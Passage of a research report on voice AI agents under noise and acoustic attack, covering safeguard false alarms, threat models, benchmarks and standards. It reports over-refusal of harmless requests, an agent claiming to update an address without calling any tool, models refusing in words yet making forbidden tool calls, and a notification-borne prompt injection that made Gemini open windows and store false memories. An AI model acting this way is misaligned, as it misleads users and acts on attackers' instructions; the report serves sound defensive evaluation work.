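| Compressing and restoring the sound | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The re-recorded attack was more fragile, probably because playback had already damaged it. A defence that looks weak in a file test could therefore work better over the air. Telling the model to ignore background noise had no effect on this attack.

The evidence comes from only one sound, tested with ten random seeds per setting. Sadasivan and colleagues did not report how the processing affected ordinary commands, so how much it would hinder users is unknown. They also warn that an attacker who knows about such a defence may adapt to it. Processing that keeps the user's speech intelligible would probably keep a stranger's intelligible too, so it would offer little protection against plain spoken commands.

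### How often a good safeguard blocks the user

Even a low false positive rate can be annoying, because nearly all commands are legitimate. Suppose a household gives 20 commands a day and a safeguard has a false positive rate of 1%:

20 × 30 × 0.01 = 6 legitimate commands blocked a month

That is 73 false alarms a year. If someone attacks the household once a year and the safeguard catches 90% of attacks, only about one alarm in 80 will be real. The owner may reasonably conclude that the safeguard is broken and turn it off. If the same household were attacked every day, more than 80% of alarms would be real.

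Combining safeguards can make this worse. If a device uses three independent checks, each with a 1% false positive rate, and blocks a command when any of them objects, the combined rate is:

1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3%

The household would then lose about 18 legitimate commands a month. Rejecting a command only when it fails all three checks would nearly eliminate false positives, but an attack would need to pass only one check.

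The average false positive rate can also be much lower than the rate in the worst situations. Suppose the household gives a tenth of its commands while other people are talking, and the false positive rate is 35% at those times and 1% otherwise. The device would block about 26 legitimate commands a month, 21 of them during conversations. A manufacturer could reduce the disruption by checking only sensitive commands, such as unlocking a door. If these make up one command in 20, a safeguard with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly block about four a year.

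## Refusals and tool use when the audio is noisy

Background noise can make a voice agent unsafe even when nobody is attacking it. A model that behaves well on clean speech could fail in four ways when a dishwasher is running or a car window is open. It could comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse, refuse a harmless one, answer a question it did not hear properly, or take the wrong action. Testers need to measure these failures separately because a change that reduces one can increase another. For example, a model that refuses whenever the audio is unclear would rarely comply with a harmful request in noise, but it would refuse so many harmless ones that it would be useless in a busy kitchen.

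### Harmful requests in poor audio

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports "anecdotal evidence" that the model's safety behaviour weakened with low-quality audio, background noise and echoes. Interruptions while the model was speaking had a similar effect. OpenAI gives no figures or noise levels, so the size of the effect is unknown.

OpenAI's published safety figures for speech come from written safety tests that it converted to synthetic audio. The model avoided unsafe responses 95% of the time with text and 93% with speech, and avoided wrongly refusing harmless requests 81% of the time with text and 82% with speech. Switching from text to speech made little difference, but the tests did not measure the effect of noise. OpenAI acknowledged that its synthetic speech might not capture background noise or people talking over each other.

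The tests in OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), which covers newer voice models, also used recordings from users who had agreed to share them. This is an improvement because such recordings include whatever noise surrounded the user. However, OpenAI discusses the results by topic, such as sexual content or emotional reliance, not by noise level, so a model could do much worse on noisy recordings without the scores showing it. OpenAI also chose cases that its previous voice models had handled badly, so the scores don't estimate how often ordinary users get unsafe responses. Its testers also tried "audio-specific perturbations", but OpenAI doesn't describe them or give separate results.

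### Noise in the training data

*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2026) is about fine-tuning, which means further training an existing model on new data. Its noise experiment concerns the recordings used for training, so it doesn't show how a model responds to a user in a noisy café.

They fine-tuned Kimi-Audio, an open audio language model, on spoken factual questions about subjects such as geography and history. All the questions were harmless, but the researchers picked the quarter that a language tool rated closest in meaning to a set of harmful requests. They then tested the model on two sets of harmful requests in synthetic speech:

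| Recordings used for fine-tuning | Complied, first set (520 requests) | Complied, second set (939 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.6% | 14.2% |
| Clean | 87.1% | 26.3% |
| With café noise | 1.0% | 11.2% |
| With traffic noise | 18.5% | 14.7% |

Adding café or traffic noise to the training recordings prevented most of the damage that clean recordings caused. Roh and colleagues suggest that the many voices in café noise made the recordings less like the harmful requests, which had a single clear speaker. This explanation does not seem to cover traffic noise, which still left one clear speaker.

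That explanation is plausible, but the difference between café and traffic noise may also be partly due to chance. When the researchers fine-tuned the same model on randomly chosen clean recordings, compliance on the first set was 5.4% with a quarter of the data, 2.9% with half and 32.7% with three quarters. When results vary this much, one result per noise type is weak evidence that the type matters. The researchers call the experiment exploratory. They don't report how the two noise-trained versions handled harmless requests, so the café version may have become less helpful as well as safer.

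In another test, a written instruction to refuse harmful requests reduced Kimi-Audio's compliance on the first set from 65.6% to zero. But such instructions can make a model refuse too much.

### Harmless requests that sound dangerous

Some spoken requests seem harmful alone but harmless when the listener can hear the background, such as a video game or an emergency response. *AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 audio language models take this context into account. The researchers generated videos of 50 scenes, extracted the sound, and mixed each soundtrack with ten such requests in synthetic speech. They then varied the voice, emotion and speaking speed to produce 3,000 recordings.

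The models wrongly refused between 17.8% and 66.2% of the harmless combinations. Refusals of the same speech without the background help to interpret this. The first column of figures below comes from working backwards from the study's combined score for the two rates:

| Model | Refused, speech alone | Refused, harmless with background |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 90% | 30% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 83% | 18% |
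| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 83% | 66% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 69% | 49% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-Audio | 42% | 43% |
| GPT-Audio-Mini | 26% | 20% |

A good model would have a high rate in the first column and a low rate in the second. GPT-Audio refused about equally often with and without the background, so the background seems to have made no overall difference. GPT-Audio-Mini wrongly refused few harmless requests, but only because it rarely refused any request.

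Kimi-Audio and Qwen2-Audio changed their behaviour most. They may have recognised the scene, or the background sound may have masked the alarming words. Masking is plausible for Qwen2-Audio, which got about 40% of words wrong in the noise test of *AHELM* (2025), a broad benchmark of audio language models. Asking each model to repeat the request would help distinguish these explanations.

Three annotators checked 50 of the recordings labeled harmless, and by majority vote they judged about 95% of them harmless in context. A few of the refusals counted as wrong may therefore have been reasonable.

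Giving the models a written description of the background lowered every model's average refusal rate, which suggests that they often failed to use information already in the sound. Asking the model to reason about the whole scene before answering also helped, lowering wrongful refusals from 43% to 18% for GPT-Audio. Yang and colleagues warn that their remedies may also reduce refusals of truly harmful requests. Background sound is also easy to fake, so an agent shouldn't treat it as proof that a dangerous request is harmless.

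Safety instructions generally raised refusal rates, in some cases to 100%. An instruction that stops a model from complying with harmful requests may therefore be a poor choice for a home where the television is often on.

### Answering without having heard

A model can also give a confident answer when the recording contains almost no usable information. Mousavi, Ivry and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AnchorPrompt* with multiple-choice questions about recordings of speech, music and other sounds. They replaced some recordings with silence and added white noise, a steady hiss, to others. The signal-to-noise ratio was −20 dB, so the noise had 100 times the energy of the original sound.

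The correct response was usually to say that the answer couldn't be determined. These are the shares of questions that the models answered anyway, with ranges covering three sets of questions:

| Model | Silence, before remedy | Silence, after | Heavy noise, before remedy | Heavy noise, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 36–73% | 0–0.5% | 20–59% | 4–10% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 17–39% | 0–0.1% | 9–28% | 3–8% |
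| Audio Flamingo 3 | 100% | 0.3–7% | 100% | 5–13% |

Both Qwen models answered more often in silence than in heavy noise. An agent whose microphone has failed could therefore be more likely to make something up than one next to a loud machine.

The remedy adds eight trained vectors between the recording and the question, where they act like a short instruction, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The researchers trained the vectors so that the model would give its usual answer when the audio was moderately damaged and decline when it was silent or extremely noisy. After this training, the models declined at most 0.3% of questions about clean recordings. An ordinary written instruction was much less useful. It made Qwen2.5-Omni guess less, but also decline up to a third of the questions about clean recordings.

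The before-and-after comparison favors the remedy because its training included both silence and −20 dB noise. The researchers trained the models to answer at −10 dB and decline at −20 dB, but didn't test the levels in between. In the cars that Stefanakis and colleagues measured, driving at 110 km/h with the front windows open fell between those levels, at −13 to −17 dB.

Reverberation was not in the training, so it is a better test of how well the remedy generalizes. With a reverberation time of one second, accuracy fell by an average of about 6.4 percentage points before the remedy and 5.5 after it. The remedy therefore taught the models when to decline but did little to help them recognize speech in an echoing room.

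### Carrying out the wrong action

An agent may hear most of a request and still get the important part wrong. Ivry, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Voice Agents under Acoustic Stress*, give the example of a user who wants a package sent to 15 Oak Street. If noise makes "fifteen" sound like "fifty", an agent that places the order immediately will send the package to the wrong house. Asking the user to repeat the number first can prevent this mistake, but it means the user has to answer one more question.

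Researchers have proposed giving the same agent the same task twice, once with the original recording and once with a degraded copy. Testers would count every wrong action, even if the agent later corrected it. This rule is sensible for a voice agent, because if it unlocks a door by mistake and relocks it a minute later, someone could have come in during that minute. They have not yet tried the method on a range of agents.

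Existing benchmarks cover part of this problem. *From Text to Voice* (Laskar, Fu et al., 2026) converted written tool-use tasks into synthetic speech and tested seven models. On one set of 313 tasks, scores were 1.8 to 4.8 points lower with speech than with text. When a model succeeded with text but failed with speech, it often chose a suitable tool but filled in a wrong detail.

Ivry and colleagues also added recorded noise from places such as cars, cafés and kitchens, at signal-to-noise ratios of 5 to 20 dB, and report that it changed the results only modestly. Those ratios are fairly easy listening conditions, though, compared with roughly 0 dB in a car at 70 km/h.

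*τ-Voice* includes a test that adds one difficulty at a time to simulated customer-service calls. These are the shares of 114 retail tasks that each company's system completed:

| Condition | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 45% | 71% | 48% | 55% |
| Noise and poor connection | 40% | 67% | 46% | 51% |
| Varied accents | 44% | 60% | 30% | 44% |
| Interruptions and other natural turn-taking | 33% | 57% | 52% | 47% |
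| Everything together | 30% | 45% | 39% | 38% |

The noisy condition lowered scores by an average of four points, much less than accents did. For a single system, four points is about five tasks, which could easily be chance, although all three systems' scores fell. The scores are already dated, since the best result on the benchmark rose from 30% to 67% in about eight months, according to the *τ-Voice* project page.

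Two reviewers examined 48 failed calls on tasks that most systems had completed with clean audio but not under realistic conditions. They attributed 16 failures to the agent mishearing something and another 16 to faulty reasoning, so better speech recognition might fix only about a third. In one call from the wider review, the agent told the customer it had updated a shipping address, but it had not called any tool.

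The systems also responded to sounds that weren't meant for them. OpenAI's ignored an average of only 6% of coughs, murmurs of agreement and remarks to other people, compared with 54% for Google's and 57% for xAI's. In a home, such agents could treat parts of a family conversation as requests.

*Audio2Tool* (Pahwa, Beedu and colleagues, 2026) tests about 30,000 spoken commands for cars, homes and wearable devices. It reports that background voices, mechanical hum and sudden sounds significantly reduce performance at signal-to-noise ratios from 15 down to −5 dB, but shows the size of the drop only in a chart. The lower ratios could explain why noise seems to matter more here than in the tests by Laskar and colleagues.

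Their main results show how much a language model loses when it depends on a speech recogniser. The speech was synthetic, with car and indoor noise mixed in. Qwen3 8B, a text model, chose the right tool this often:

| Type of request | Correct text | Recogniser's transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Short, direct command | 86% | 78% |
| Command with a setting, such as a temperature | 77% | 67% |
| Several requests in one sentence | 61% | 48% |
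| Request hidden in long, irrelevant speech | 81% | 67% |
| Request that the user corrects midway | 75% | 62% |

A voice agent must choose the right tool and also get the details right. For commands with a setting, the model got everything right only 10% of the time when given the correct text and 11% when given the transcript. The score was just as low without transcription errors, so the cause must be the model or very strict scoring.

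The hardest requests for a home or car voice agent are those made while a second person gives a different command in the background. On these requests, Qwen3-Omni, which processes audio directly, chose the right tool 42% of the time and got the whole call right 12% of the time. A confirmation prompt would let users catch some of these errors if they listen to the details before agreeing.

### Filters that read a transcript

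Developers often add a filter that checks text for harmful content. For GPT-4o, OpenAI ran one on transcripts of both the user's speech and the model's reply. Such a filter checks only the transcript, so its input includes any errors the speech recogniser makes.

Suppose a filter catches 95% of harmful requests, but only when the transcript has three key words right. If the recogniser gets each word wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, the filter catches:

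0.95 × 0.9³ ≈ 69%

If it gets 41% of words wrong, the average that Saini and colleagues found in their noisiest simulated rooms, the filter catches:

0.95 × 0.59³ ≈ 20%

A request that the filter misses is dangerous only if the model interprets it correctly. If both use the same transcript, an error that hides the request from the filter will often hide it from the model too. But an audio language model processes the audio directly, so it may correctly interpret a request that the filter's speech recogniser garbled.

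A filter that reads a separate recogniser's transcript can have a more accurate record of the user's words than a model that takes in sound directly. In the noise test of *AHELM*, three of the five best systems used a separate recogniser and got about 5% of words wrong. A December 2024 preview of GPT-4o Audio, which took in sound directly, got 45% wrong. Both kinds of system have changed since, so a developer would need to compare the current model and recogniser on the same noisy speech.

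Transcripts can also cause false positives. The filter may block words that the recogniser transcribed but nobody spoke. From an *AOR-Bench* recording, it would receive only the alarming sentence, without the game or emergency that explains it.

Checking the model's reply avoids some of these problems, because noise in the user's room can't garble it. But an agent can unlock a door while saying something harmless or nothing at all, so the tool call needs its own check.

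### Real recordings and added noise

Nearly all the measured effects of noise in this section come from files that researchers altered on a computer:

| Source | Speech or other sound | Noise or background |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-Live | Users' recordings and synthetic speech | Whatever surrounded the users, with no separate results |
| Roh and colleagues | Recorded speakers for training, synthetic speech for testing | Café and traffic noise added to the training files |
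| Yang and colleagues | Synthetic speech | Soundtracks from generated videos |
| Mousavi and colleagues | Existing recordings | White noise, silence or reverberation |
| Laskar and colleagues | Synthetic speech | Recorded noise mixed in |
| *τ-Voice* | Synthetic speech | Recorded noise mixed in, plus telephone effects |
| Pahwa and colleagues | Synthetic speech | Car, indoor and other noise mixed in |

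None of these comparisons played the same requests aloud in both a quiet room and a noisy one. A product's audio front end might remove much of the noise, but real users also mumble, turn away from the microphone and speak from the next room, which synthetic voices don't do.

OpenAI could estimate the signal-to-noise ratio of each user recording it already has and report unsafe responses and wrongful refusals separately for quiet and noisy audio. People probably ask for different things in a car than at a desk, so the company would need to compare similar requests. Playing a sample of these requests aloud at several noise levels would then show whether the noise itself caused any difference.

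## What a realistic deployment threat model should include

A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows, owns and can reach. Without one, a success rate is hard to interpret. An attack that works 80% of the time is much more alarming if anyone on the pavement can try it than if it takes laboratory equipment half a metre from the device. *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attacks on speech and speaker recognition, proposes a common framework for comparing assumptions about attackers. Later studies add items that matter for agents that can act.

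### The attacker

Abdullah and colleagues distinguish targeted attacks, which must produce a particular output, from untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong output. Some target outputs are harder to produce than others. For example, getting a recogniser to transcribe "lock" as "clock" is probably easier than getting it to transcribe "lock" as "open".

Agents give attackers further goals. *Voice Agents* (2026) describes attacks that keep an agent talking so that it can't act, and others that recover a speaker's identity from units of speech whose transcript looks harmless. *BarrierBypass* notes that an attacker may also only want to wake a device so that it records the room.

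Position and equipment determine who could carry out the attack. Abdullah and colleagues put the maximum distance between an attacker's loudspeaker and the device in an average American room at about 20 feet (6 metres), but many laboratory tests use much shorter distances. The attack in *BarrierBypass* needs only a portable loudspeaker, which cost about $50 in 2023, and Ling and colleagues limit their attacker to ordinary consumer loudspeakers. Fewer people could carry out attacks that need an ultrasonic transmitter. For a car, the threat model should also specify whether the sound comes from a passenger, the stereo, another device or outside.

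Abdullah and colleagues define four levels of attacker knowledge about the target. A white-box attacker knows every component, and a grey-box attacker knows some of them. A black-box attacker knows only what the system is for, such as transcribing English, and a no-box attacker doesn't even know that. Ling and colleagues' attacker falls between these levels because it has no access to the target's internals but has full access to a similar model.

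In 2020, it was unrealistic to assume that an attacker had full knowledge of a commercial assistant, because companies kept the designs of Alexa and Siri secret. Today, anyone can download some of the models that voice agents run on. The threat model for an agent built on one of these should assume that the attacker has a copy of the model.

Knowledge of the room seems to matter less, because Schönherr and colleagues found no clear benefit from tailoring their attacks to it. Testers shouldn't assume that a large, echoing room is safe. Of the three ordinary rooms in *IMPERIO*, the attacks worked best in the most reverberant, a lecture room of 77 square metres, although only a few sounds worked in any of the three.

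The threat model should state when the attacker acts and how many attempts are possible. In *BarrierBypass*, the attacker usually waits until the residents are out. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, the attacker has to act while the user is talking to the agent, but doesn't need perfect timing. A flatmate can try every day for a month, whereas someone walking past may get one chance.

Finally, the threat model should specify how important it is for the attacker to avoid being heard. The sound can be inaudible, audible but unintelligible, or clear but played when nobody is home. Someone may also discover the attack later. Google's *Android's Agentic Future* describes activity logs that let users see what its Gemini assistant has done. Such a log could deter a flatmate, though it may not stop a burglar.

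### The device and the people around it

A device's state can matter as much as the attacker's skill. The device may be asleep, playing music, in the middle of a conversation or offline. Wang and colleagues note that some agents split their work between the device and a remote server, and may follow different rules when the connection fails. They recommend testing each mode separately and making sure that the fallback never has more authority than the normal mode. Manufacturers may compress a model to fit a small device, and studies of other models show that compression can change how they behave under attack. Testers should therefore use the version that customers get.

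The threat model should list every tool the agent can use and what each requires, such as a PIN, a recognised voice or an unlocked phone. It should also cover memory, because a stored instruction can affect a later user. Testers should check later sessions for its effects, then check again after deleting the instruction.

*Piggybacking on Perception* treats the user's voice as the only trusted source and every other sound as untrusted. That rule is reasonable for a personal phone but poor for a household, where a partner, a child and a guest may all give the agent legitimate commands, though not the same ones. A home threat model should list people and what each may do, so that testers can tell whether a guest who opens the garage has attacked the system or used it correctly.

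Harm depends on the action, the circumstances and how quickly someone can reverse it. Turning on a lamp is usually trivial, but *BarrierBypass* warns that turning on a stove in an empty house could start a fire. Some harms are permanent, such as revealing a location or a private message to a stranger.

### Hearing, trusting and acting

Wang and colleagues' survey, from October 2026, follows sound from the microphone to its effect in the world. Their model has four main stages:

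1. The device captures and interprets the sound.
2. The agent works out who spoke, whether they were addressing it, and whether they may give this instruction.
3. The agent combines the information with its memory and decides what to do.
4. Software authorises and carries out the action.

How the device and remote servers share the work also affects every stage, as does how developers change the model before and after release.

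The survey expresses the second stage in three lines:

(ŝ, d̂) = G(x, c)

â = P(ŝ, d̂, u, c)

a* = P(s*, d*, u, c)

Here x is the sound and c is the context. The agent uses G to estimate the speaker, ŝ, and the person or device being addressed, d̂. The permission rule, P, gives 1 if the requested operation, u, is allowed and 0 if it is not. Starred terms are the true values. Security fails when â = 1 but a* = 0, meaning the agent allows an operation that the rule forbids for the true speaker and addressee.

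Suppose a character in a television drama asks another to open the garage. The agent transcribes every word correctly but concludes that its owner was speaking to it. Because the owner is allowed to open the garage, the agent treats the request as authorized (â = 1). The request was actually unauthorized (a* = 0), since it came from an actor speaking to another actor. Better speech recognition wouldn't prevent this failure and might make it more likely.

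The formula can't detect a bad permission rule because the same rule, P, appears in both lines. If a smart speaker correctly identifies a voice as unfamiliar but its settings let unfamiliar voices unlock the door, â and a* are both 1 and the formula doesn't count a failure. Sugawara and colleagues found settings like these on home assistants in 2020. Evaluators therefore need to check whether the permission rule matches what the owner would want, as well as whether the agent applies it to the right person.

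Trusting a command and executing it are also separate. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which models refused harmful requests in words but made the forbidden tool call. The reverse can also happen, as when an agent agrees to unlock a door but the lock requires a PIN. A tester who reads only the replies would wrongly record the first case as safe and the second as a successful attack.

Information can also get lost between stages. A device with several microphones might detect that a voice came from the direction of the television. If it then passes only plain text to the language model, the software that approves tool calls can't use the voice's direction. Wang and colleagues found that existing permission controls rarely use information about who spoke or whom they were addressing. They recommend keeping this information attached to the instruction until the action takes place.

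### What the main studies assumed and tested

Four studies that played sounds aloud show how unevenly researchers have covered these items:

| Item | Schönherr and colleagues | *BarrierBypass* | Ling and colleagues | *Piggybacking on Perception* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Tested: exact text from a recogniser | Tested: short command to two smart speakers | Tested: harmful answers from a model | Tested: unwanted actions |
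| Position | Tested: several rooms | Tested: behind a door, window or wall | Tested: 1–4 m | Tested: angles, plus single outcomes at 2–5 m |
| Equipment | Tested: ordinary loudspeaker | Tested: loudspeakers, some on drones | Tested: ordinary loudspeaker | Tested: loudspeaker and ultrasonic equipment |
| Knowledge of the model | Assumed: complete | Tested: none needed | Tested: access to a similar model | Tested: no access to internals |
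| Timing | Left out | Assumed: user away or busy | Left out | Tested: during the user's speech |
| Being heard | Estimated with a model of hearing | Assumed: nobody notices | Tested: 32 listeners | Tested: 20 phone users |
| Safeguards | Left out | Tested: the speakers' own | Tested: the model's refusals | Tested: one phone's own |
| Harm | Left out | Assumed: depends on linked devices | Tested: harmful text only | One demonstration: shared location |

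Researchers have tested position and equipment more thoroughly than timing and harm, which is understandable because moving a loudspeaker is easier than arranging for an agent to transfer real money. But a manufacturer deciding whether to add a confirmation step most needs to know about harm.

Evaluators shouldn't combine the most worrying entry from each column of the table, because that would create an attacker who knows everything about the model, works through a closed door and remains inaudible. None of the four studies tested this combination, and the abilities may conflict. For example, a door that weakens a clear voice by 20 dB could remove a faint hidden signal.

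The table partly supports Cullen and colleagues' complaint that researchers neglect how noticeable attacks are. Two of the four studies tested whether people noticed the attacks, but Ling and colleagues used a separate listening test. Only *Piggybacking on Perception* tested whether people noticed an attack while using the product.

### Do attacks work outside the laboratory?

Researchers disagree about how much these attacks matter in practice. The sceptical case draws largely on Abdullah and colleagues, who examined 18 published attacks. Researchers had sent ten only as files or over a telephone line, and the other eight through the air. Of those eight, only the laser attack had a reported range of more than two metres. Abdullah and colleagues also emailed the researchers about untested conditions, and many replied that they didn't expect their attacks to work on other systems.

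Abdullah and colleagues trained copies of the same recogniser on the same data, with the same settings and random seed. Sounds optimised to fool one copy almost always failed on another. They attribute this to tiny variations in how graphics processors carry out calculations, which lead each copy to learn slightly different boundaries between sounds. If so, even an attacker who knew exactly how a company had trained its recogniser couldn't rely on a copy of it to develop attacks.

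*BarrierBypass* accepts much of this criticism. It suggests that manufacturers haven't developed defences against hidden commands because they consider such attacks impractical.

The failed transfers involved sounds that researchers had optimised against a particular model, but Abdullah and colleagues' survey lists ultrasound, lasers and simpler distortions of speech as working on several systems. They urge researchers to concentrate on defending against attacks that need no inside knowledge. Some of the team had developed two of the distortion attacks, so they had an interest in that comparison, but other teams had demonstrated the laser and ultrasonic attacks on commercial products.

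One reason for continued concern is that an attacker can use clear speech, as in *BarrierBypass*, and the transfer problem hardly applies to clear speech.

Second, a broadcast can reach many devices at once, so even an unreliable attack could succeed somewhere.

Third, agents can do more than the recognisers that Abdullah and colleagues studied. *Voice Agents* argues that memory and the ability to act give attackers more to exploit. A false transcript from an older system might have had no effect, but an agent could store it, act on it or send it to someone. Greater capability can also help the defender, because an agent can notice an odd request and ask the user about it, but whether it does so needs to be tested.

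Later evidence has weakened the sceptics' argument about transfer between models. Abdullah and colleagues allowed that an attack might transfer between a model and a further-trained version of it. In 2026, Chen and colleagues' sounds transferred from open models to commercial services running close relatives of those models. Many products now build on a few open models, so this exception covers much more than it did in 2020. But Chen and colleagues sent the sounds as files, so their results don't address the objection that hidden sounds often stop working when played aloud in a room.

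*Piggybacking on Perception* overstates its results when it presents them as realistic lower bounds. A lower bound requires tests at least as hard as normal use, but the angle tests used a single loudspeaker only half a metre from the device.

The sceptics therefore have good evidence for doubting attacks that aim hidden sounds at a closed product from across a room. That evidence is much less relevant to attacks that use plain speech, or to agents that run a model the attacker can download. Neither side has measured how often attacks happen in homes and cars.

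### A small chance across many devices

An invented example shows how both sides can be right. Suppose that an attack has to pass four stages:

| Stage | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| The sound reaches a device that is awake | 0.5 |
| The agent understands the command | 0.4 |
| The agent accepts it as a legitimate instruction | 0.6 |
| The action goes through | 0.3 |

If each figure is the chance of passing that stage after passing all the earlier ones, the overall chance is:

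0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.036, or 3.6%

For one attempt on one device, the attack will probably fail. If a broadcast reaches 10,000 such devices, the expected number of successes is:

10,000 × 0.036 = 360

Persistence has a similar effect on a single household. If a neighbour makes 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.036)²⁰ ≈ 52%

The stages may not be independent, which matters when the four figures come from separate tests. Suppose half the homes are quiet and half are noisy. The chances of passing the first two stages are 0.8 and 0.7 in quiet homes, and 0.2 and 0.1 in noisy ones. The averages are still 0.5 and 0.4, but the same homes tend to pass both stages. The chance of passing both is then 29% instead of 20%, which raises the overall rate to 5.2%, or about 520 devices. Multiplying averages from separate tests would underestimate the risk in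 this case, but it could overestimate it in others, for example if the devices that pick up sound best also have the strictest permission checks.

The devices may not be independent of each other either. If they were, the number of successes would probably fall between about 320 and 400. But identical devices with the same software and settings might all respond the same way at the last stage. If there is a 30% chance that the action goes through on every device that reaches that stage, and a 70% chance that it goes through on none, the average is still 360, but the actual number of successes would be either about 1,200 or zero.

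The example also helps to compare defences. Requiring a PIN might lower the last figure from 0.3 to 0.03, and the expected successes from 360 to 36. Halving the chance that the agent understands a hostile command would reduce them only to 180, and might make the device worse at understanding its owner. The best choice also depends on the harm, since 36 unlocked doors could be much more serious than 360 lamps switching on.

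### Routes that need no sound

Attackers usually choose the easiest route, which may not involve a loudspeaker. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) describes an attack on Google's Gemini voice assistant that began with an ordinary phone notification, such as a text or WhatsApp message. In demonstrations, the researchers opened connected windows, started a video call that streamed from the victim's phone, made Gemini read out a fake message attributed to a real contact, and stored false information in Gemini's long-term memory.

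The attacker didn't need to be near the victim or know anything about the room. The only voice involved was the user's own, so speaker recognition and replay detection would have found nothing wrong. The user appeared to have approved the action, but had been misled about what they were approving. Testers should therefore check both whether the agent asks for confirmation and whether users understand what they are confirming.

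SafeBreach reported the problem to Google in August 2025, and Google confirmed in November that improvements to its content filter had dealt with it. The researchers found no evidence that anyone had used the attack in the real world, according to TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users*.

Cars have similar weaknesses in the online services behind their apps. In 2024, the security researcher Sam Curry and three others found flaws in Kia's web systems that let them unlock and start a car remotely using only its number plate number. Kia has since fixed the flaws. A thief who could exploit a flaw like this would have no reason to attack the car's voice assistant with sound.

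These cases weaken the argument for spending heavily on exotic acoustic defences while easier routes of attack remain open. Sound still matters, because a visitor or an abusive partner with no technical skill may be in the room and able to speak to the agent. Several routes also end at the same tool call, so a firm rule that Gemini can't open a window without a PIN could stop both a spoken command and a malicious notification. It wouldn't help against someone who controls the window through a separate app.

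### What standards and law already require

Two sets of acoustic standards and two sets of legal rules are relevant here, but none of them specifies a security test that uses sound.

*Methods and procedures for evaluating performance of voice-controlled devices and functions* (TS 103 504, 2026), from the European standards body ETSI, covers assistants that people talk to from a distance but has no section on hostile sound. It describes a home-like test room, including its floor plan, reverberation and background noise, and ways to imitate such a room in a laboratory. It also covers vehicle noise, the artificial talker, device position and sample size. The measures include word error rate, missed and accidental activations, and how often and how quickly the device completes a task.

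Security testers could still use the standard by running its ordinary commands, then playing attacks in the same room under the same conditions. That would give them a baseline of harmless commands, which many attack studies lack. ETSI's *Methods for reproducing reverberation for communication device measurements* (2026) could help different laboratories create similar echoes.

The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, has a standard for hands-free speech in cars called P.1110. It covers speech quality, echo cancellation and background noise, and includes a method for reproducing driving noise through loudspeakers inside the car. The standard is about how well people can hold a phone call and does not test whether an assistant obeys the wrong person. But testers could use its noise method to play attacks in a parked car under conditions closer to driving.

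The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, including home assistants. It came into force in December 2024 and will apply in full from 11 December 2027 (Kokx, 2025, *CEN-CLC JTC 13 / WG 9*). The Act sets out what manufacturers must achieve but leaves many technical details to standards (CADE, *ETSI opens approval process for 17 standards*). ETSI released final drafts of 17 of these standards on 13 August 2026 (Infosecurity Magazine, *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support Cyber Resilience Act*) and expected the approval process to run from September to November.

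A test with hostile sound would fit well in ETSI's *Cybersecurity requirements for smart home general purpose virtual assistants* (2026), a draft written to support the Act. Whether manufacturers will need to run one depends on the final standard and on how they choose to show compliance. ETSI's earlier specification, *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things; Requirements for Smart Voice-Controlled Devices* (2024), also covers the security of voice devices.

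The Act's reporting rules may improve the evidence sooner by revealing attacks that would otherwise have stayed private. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. However, a manufacturer that designed its device to obey a stranger's clear voice might not consider this a vulnerability.

The Act largely leaves cars to separate rules, including UN Regulation 155. That regulation requires manufacturers to manage cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life and to test whether their protections work before a new type of vehicle is approved. It doesn't prescribe a test in which someone plays commands to the car's microphone, so a manufacturer would need to identify hostile sound as a risk before testing for it.

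Both sets of rules could omit links between products. Sugawara and colleagues, for example, opened a Ford through a home assistant. The command entered through a speaker in a house, but the sensitive action took place in the car, so testing the two devices separately could miss that route.

### What an evaluation report should disclose

Readers need enough detail to judge whether a result applies to their own home, car or product. Evaluators can provide this without publishing the hostile sounds, the wording of the commands or the methods used to make them. A report should state:

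- what the attacker wanted, and exactly what counted as success
- what the attacker knew about the model, the device and the room, and how many attempts the attacker had
- which loudspeaker or other equipment the evaluators used, and its distance, angle and any obstacle in the way
- how loud the attack was at its source and at the device, with the two-part signal-to-noise ratio or separate sound levels
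- the size, reverberation time and background noise of the room or, for a car, the speed, windows, fan and stereo
- the device, microphone, software version and test date, and whether the front end and wake word were active
- the agent's settings, tools, permissions and stored memories, and whether it was online
- who was present, whether the user was speaking, and whether anyone noticed the attack
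- how often harmless commands worked from the same place and in the same noise
- the number of separate playbacks, how the evaluators chose the sounds and positions, and how many they discarded
- how often each safeguard stopped an attack and how often it blocked a legitimate user
- what happened at each stage, including what the agent heard, accepted, stored, proposed, authorised and carried out
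- what harm followed or could have followed, and whether the user could stop or reverse it

Wang and colleagues recommend recording each stage's results separately. This would let a later evaluator replace one outdated figure, such as how often the agent understands the command, without discarding the rest of the test. The evaluator would still need to check that the change hadn't affected later stages.
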